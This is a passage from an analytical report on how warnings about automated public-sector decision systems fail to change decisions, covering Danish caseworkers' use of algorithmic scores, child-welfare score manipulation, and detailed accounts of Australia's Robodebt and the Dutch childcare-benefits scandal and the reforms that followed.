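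Of the 23 who voted on whether to request medical records, nine would let the algorithm decide and 14 wanted its advice. Job centres have to pay doctors for these records, and managers must approve the cost. Caseworkers said an AI recommendation would strengthen their case. They also thought advice on work placements would help them persuade jobseekers.

A score could therefore give a junior caseworker some of the authority that their position lacks. This could help a jobseeker who needs an expensive assessment. But the caseworker has little reason to check a recommendation that supports the request, and the manager may treat such a recommendation as independent confirmation of the caseworker's opinion. The caseworker can also leave out recommendations that don't support the request.

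The Danish evidence is mostly about what people expected to do. Flügge and colleagues also interviewed caseworkers and observed six meetings, but these were with jobseekers, so the researchers did not see anyone use a score to win an argument with a manager.

Staff who need a particular score may manipulate it. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), caseworkers often manipulated scores from an assessment called CANS to raise foster parents' pay, because good homes were scarce. Allegheny County deliberately told its staff little about how its model worked, to prevent such manipulation. Staff experimented anyway, for example by leaving out a family member and rerunning the model to see how the score changed. One worker was wary of entering too many allegations if they might raise the score unfairly.

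An override record would miss this. A worker who thinks a score is wrong but expects trouble for overriding it can adjust the inputs until the score looks right, which avoids the form, the supervisor and the monthly meeting. The file then makes it look as if the worker agreed with the system. To detect the change, the agency would have to keep every version of the score and compare the worker's entries with the original report.

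## Official inquiries into warnings that did not change decisions

Recordings and interviews mostly cover frontline offices. A warning about the system itself has to go to more senior people, whom researchers rarely get to observe. Official inquiries can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so they can reach those people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated an Australian programme that used an unlawful calculation to demand money from benefit recipients. The commission obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, so it could compare what officials wrote at the time with what they later said they knew.

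Even so, the Royal Commission had little direct evidence of what happened and had to quote emails and briefs at length. Early meetings between the two departments had no minutes, and witnesses with reputations to protect gave conflicting accounts of who had told whom.

An inquiry also can't establish how often organisations ignore warnings, because governments set one up only after something has gone badly wrong. Suppose staff raise warnings about 100 programmes, and managers act on 95 of them. If the other five programmes become scandals, every inquiry will find an ignored warning.

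### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt divided that amount evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

For example, suppose a shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the system calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The worker then receives a demand for $5,850 despite owing nothing.

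Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, contacting the recipient and often the employer. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments with minimal staff involvement. People could correct the figures online, but many never saw the letter because they had moved. Others confirmed that the total was right without being warned that the system would then average it. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes both problems. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

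Robodebt used a simple automated rule and did not use machine learning. It is relevant to AI decision support because staff who find a fault in either kind of system need someone with authority to act on it. Robodebt's fault was easier to demonstrate than most errors in a risk score, since a few payslips were enough to show it.

Robodebt's fault affected the whole scheme, so nobody could fix it by overriding a single case. In early 2017 the minister responsible added a manual step before averaging could produce a debt. This step did not make the averaged figures accurate, and the department still used averaging to calculate between 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years.

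### The lawyers' warning

The Department of Human Services designed and ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. Human Services found that year that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, but their frequency was a good reason to stop and investigate. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released a summary of the commission's report that includes these findings.

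In January 2015, a Social Services manager strongly advised against the proposal. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its draft briefing. The final briefing still told ministers that new legislation would be needed, and the social services minister, Scott Morrison, asked the departments to work on it. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging. It said that the way income was assessed would not change and that no legislation was needed.

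The lawyers' warning had therefore reached a minister before it disappeared from the documents. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, found out more about how this happened. It concluded that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging.

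Social Services acted as a second reviewer, but it relied on the first department's description of what it was reviewing. Such a review offers little protection, even if the reviewer is conscientious and knows the law.

### What happened to the staff who spoke up

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, became concerned that the process did not gather enough information to calculate debts properly. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, then with her director. In January 2017 the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, emailed staff to say that the way it calculated debts had not changed. Taylor replied that Campbell was "being misled" and described herself as a loyal employee who had "only ever raised concerns in-house", The Canberra Times reported.

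Taylor noticed a fault, explained it and took it to the top of the department, which is almost everything that people could be trained to do when speaking up. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns or with those of another whistleblower.

The department suspended averaging for some reviews in February 2017 but resumed it that August. According to The New Daily (2024), a later inquiry into officials' conduct found that Campbell had caused the resumption when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate. The inquiry also found that she had created a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme.

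In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department, far more than planners had assumed. This mattered because the system would average the income of anyone who did not reply. Staff drafted a briefing on the results for Campbell, but a general manager decided not to send it. The Royal Commission could not establish whether someone told her in person or whether her staff were afraid to give her bad news.

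A more junior official at Social Services, Kristin Lumley, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017. Her request to seek outside legal advice was refused, but in 2018 a branch manager who had come to share her concerns agreed to it. That August, the law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft advising that the law did not allow averaging in this way. Lumley prompted a colleague to raise it with the branch manager, compiled a folder of all the earlier advice and asked again in December. The department paid the firm's bill but never asked it to finalise the draft. The Royal Commission concluded that the branch manager had not passed the draft on to the people who most needed to see it.

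Superiors who asked the right question could also get an unreliable answer. Campbell's successor, Renee Leon, said she asked the department's chief lawyer more than once in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful, and the lawyer said yes. The Royal Commission found that the lawyer had no reasonable basis for this assurance. It pointed out that a franker answer would have raised the question of why the lawyer had not given it a year earlier. Someone who has defended a system may therefore be a poor choice to review it, whatever their rank or expertise.

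### Why outside checks did not stop it

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined Robodebt in 2017. Social Services first gave him only a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When he asked for earlier advice, it sent the 2014 opinion and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

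The Ombudsman's report found technical problems with Robodebt but concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. An outside review that relies on the department's own account can therefore make it harder for staff to press an internal warning, because managers can reply that somebody independent has already checked.

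Several members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals set debts aside because averaging a person's income could not by itself prove that they owed money. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

It took two Federal Court cases to change the government's position. During the first, the department sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who concluded in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not support a debt. Even this opinion took five weeks to reach the minister. In November, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income.

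Pressure to save money was a common cause of these failures. The government expected A$1.7 billion from a package of welfare measures, most of which depended on Robodebt, and officials knew how much ministers wanted it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also blamed a rushed timetable and a deputy secretary who put unreasonable pressure on her staff despite clearly identified concerns. A manager who passed a warning upwards would have been bringing bad news about a commitment already in the government's budget.

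### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch benefits scandal affected thousands of parents, and the tax administration ordered many of them to repay large sums. The algorithm was only one part of the scandal, although people often describe it as an algorithm scandal.

The benefits office used a risk-classification model to choose which applications its staff should check. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's use of Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as a risk indicator was unlawful. Staff reviewed the selected applications, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that they received no information about why an application had a high score, which would have made the reason difficult to challenge.

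The recovery rules caused harm regardless of how the office selected families, so even a perfectly fair model would have left parents exposed to them. A parent who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit, even if only a small amount was missing. Proportionate penalties would have greatly reduced the harm done by a biased model.

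The best-known internal warning was about the benefits office's treatment of parents, not the model. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the office, wrote a memo about roughly 300 families who had used the same childminding agency. The office had stopped their benefits during a fraud investigation. Palmen advised managers that it had treated the parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the first compensation came more than two years later. The memo became widely known only in 2020, the year a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, its report on the affair.

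Palmen's memo is therefore good evidence of what can happen to a legal warning in a hierarchy, but it does not show that managers ignored a warning about an algorithm. The Data Protection Authority established what was wrong with the model, but its findings include little about whether anyone inside the office had objected to it.

### Where each warning stopped

| Warning | Noticed | Voiced | Passed upwards | Action taken |
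|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt: legal advice, 2014–15 | Yes | Yes | To ministers, but not in the Cabinet proposal | Scheme went ahead |
| Robodebt: pilot results, 2015 | Yes | In a draft briefing | Not in writing | Scheme went ahead |
| Robodebt: Taylor's concerns, 2016–17 | Yes | Yes | To the head of the department | Averaging continued after a partial pause |
| Robodebt: outside legal advice, 2018 | Yes | Yes | To a branch manager | Draft left unfinished |
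| Netherlands: Palmen's memo, 2017 | Yes | Yes | To managers at the benefits office | No compensation until 2019 |

Every entry in the first column is "yes" because an error that nobody notices leaves no warning for an inquiry to trace. The second column has a similar problem, since a junior who noticed a fault and kept quiet would rarely appear in the documents. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, notes that anonymous public servants told the inquiry they had felt silenced, but we can't tell how many others never tried to speak up.

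The later columns show that all five warnings were put in writing and still did not change the decision. In the simulated operations described earlier, the main difficulty was getting juniors to challenge a senior at all. In these five cases, training more people to speak up would have achieved little unless managers also had to respond.

Palmen and the government lawyers also had expertise that their superiors lacked. This was not enough to change the decisions, because their superiors could decide what to do with the advice without having to show that it was wrong.

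### Were the warnings as clear as they look now?

The people running an inquiry know which warnings turned out to be right. The managers who received those warnings also had many other emails, some about problems that never materialised. The Royal Commission collected more than 10,000 exhibits, roughly one for every 95 documents the government produced, and a reader who sees only the exhibits could easily think the danger was obvious.

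The National Anti-Corruption Commission gives this objection some support. It concluded that the situation was less clear than the Royal Commission had found. Two Human Services officials honestly believed that averaging was an established practice that needed no new law. Two officials at Social Services thought legislation was necessary but changed their minds in March 2015.

The two commissions also disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why the proposal no longer mentioned a need for legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission noted that the proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, and that ministers had to rely on their departments. It reasoned that his department would probably have reassured him if he had asked. This is close to the theoretical case of a busy superior who approves a subordinate's work because checking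 it seems unnecessary.

It cleared Morrison, Campbell and two others of corrupt conduct, but it applied a narrower test than the Royal Commission had. It still agreed with many of the criticisms of how officials had run the scheme and responded to complaints.

The best answer to the hindsight objection is evidence written down before the outcome was known, such as the 2014 legal advice, the comparison with manual calculations and Taylor's email. The anonymous submissions described by Johnson (2023), in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*, are weaker evidence. In them, frontline staff claimed that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal, but they wrote this after the scandal had made the illegality common knowledge.

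Managers also did not need to know that a warning was right before investigating it. Even a manager who gave the lawyers a one-in-ten chance of being right would have had good reason to spend a few weeks getting independent advice on a scheme this large. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that such advice would very likely have prevented Cabinet from approving the scheme without new legislation.

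The Dutch managers have a better excuse for applying the recovery rules than for ignoring Palmen's memo. The country's highest administrative court upheld the strict interpretation of the rules until 2019, so an official could reasonably have believed that the rules were lawful. But the memo concerned how the office treated a particular group of families, and managers could have acted on it without waiting for the court to change its interpretation.

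### Changes since the inquiries

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, several of which deal with the points where warnings stopped. It recommended that departments attach any legal advice about the need for new legislation to proposals for Cabinet, and that they finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. It also recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and that managers have a process for reviewing and responding to feedback from frontline staff.

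In February 2026 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the government had implemented five recommendations on budget proposals, five on the Ombudsman, and most of those on government lawyers. The update did not cover the recommendation on staff feedback, the one closest to Taylor's case.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission predicts that these changes will be enough to prevent similar misconduct. It also says the budget recommendations include a requirement to obtain independent legal advice, but their published wording only requires departments to attach existing advice and state whether the government's own law office agrees with it. If officials had followed this rule honestly, Cabinet would have received the 2014 opinion. The rule would do less about a department that avoids asking for advice, as Human Services did until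 January 2017.

Penalties might also change how managers respond to warnings. *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music* (Wong, 2024) reported that the conduct inquiry found 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code 97 times. Managers may now take warnings more seriously because they could later have to explain why they ignored one. They might also prefer to hear warnings in person, which leaves no record.

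The Netherlands strengthened its whistleblower protections in 2023, and staff can now report wrongdoing to an outside authority without first telling their employer. This could help people who are afraid to speak up, and it gives those whose managers have ignored them somewhere else to report. But as the Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt showed, an outside authority also needs access to the original documents.

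There is no good evidence yet that any of these changes makes managers more likely to act on a warning. The number of whistleblower reports would be a poor measure because it could rise if staff trust the process more or if more is going wrong. The three-month rule for legal advice is easier to assess, since auditors could count how many drafts departments finalise on time, read the reasons for abandoning the rest, and check whether the advice reached someone with the power to stop the programme.
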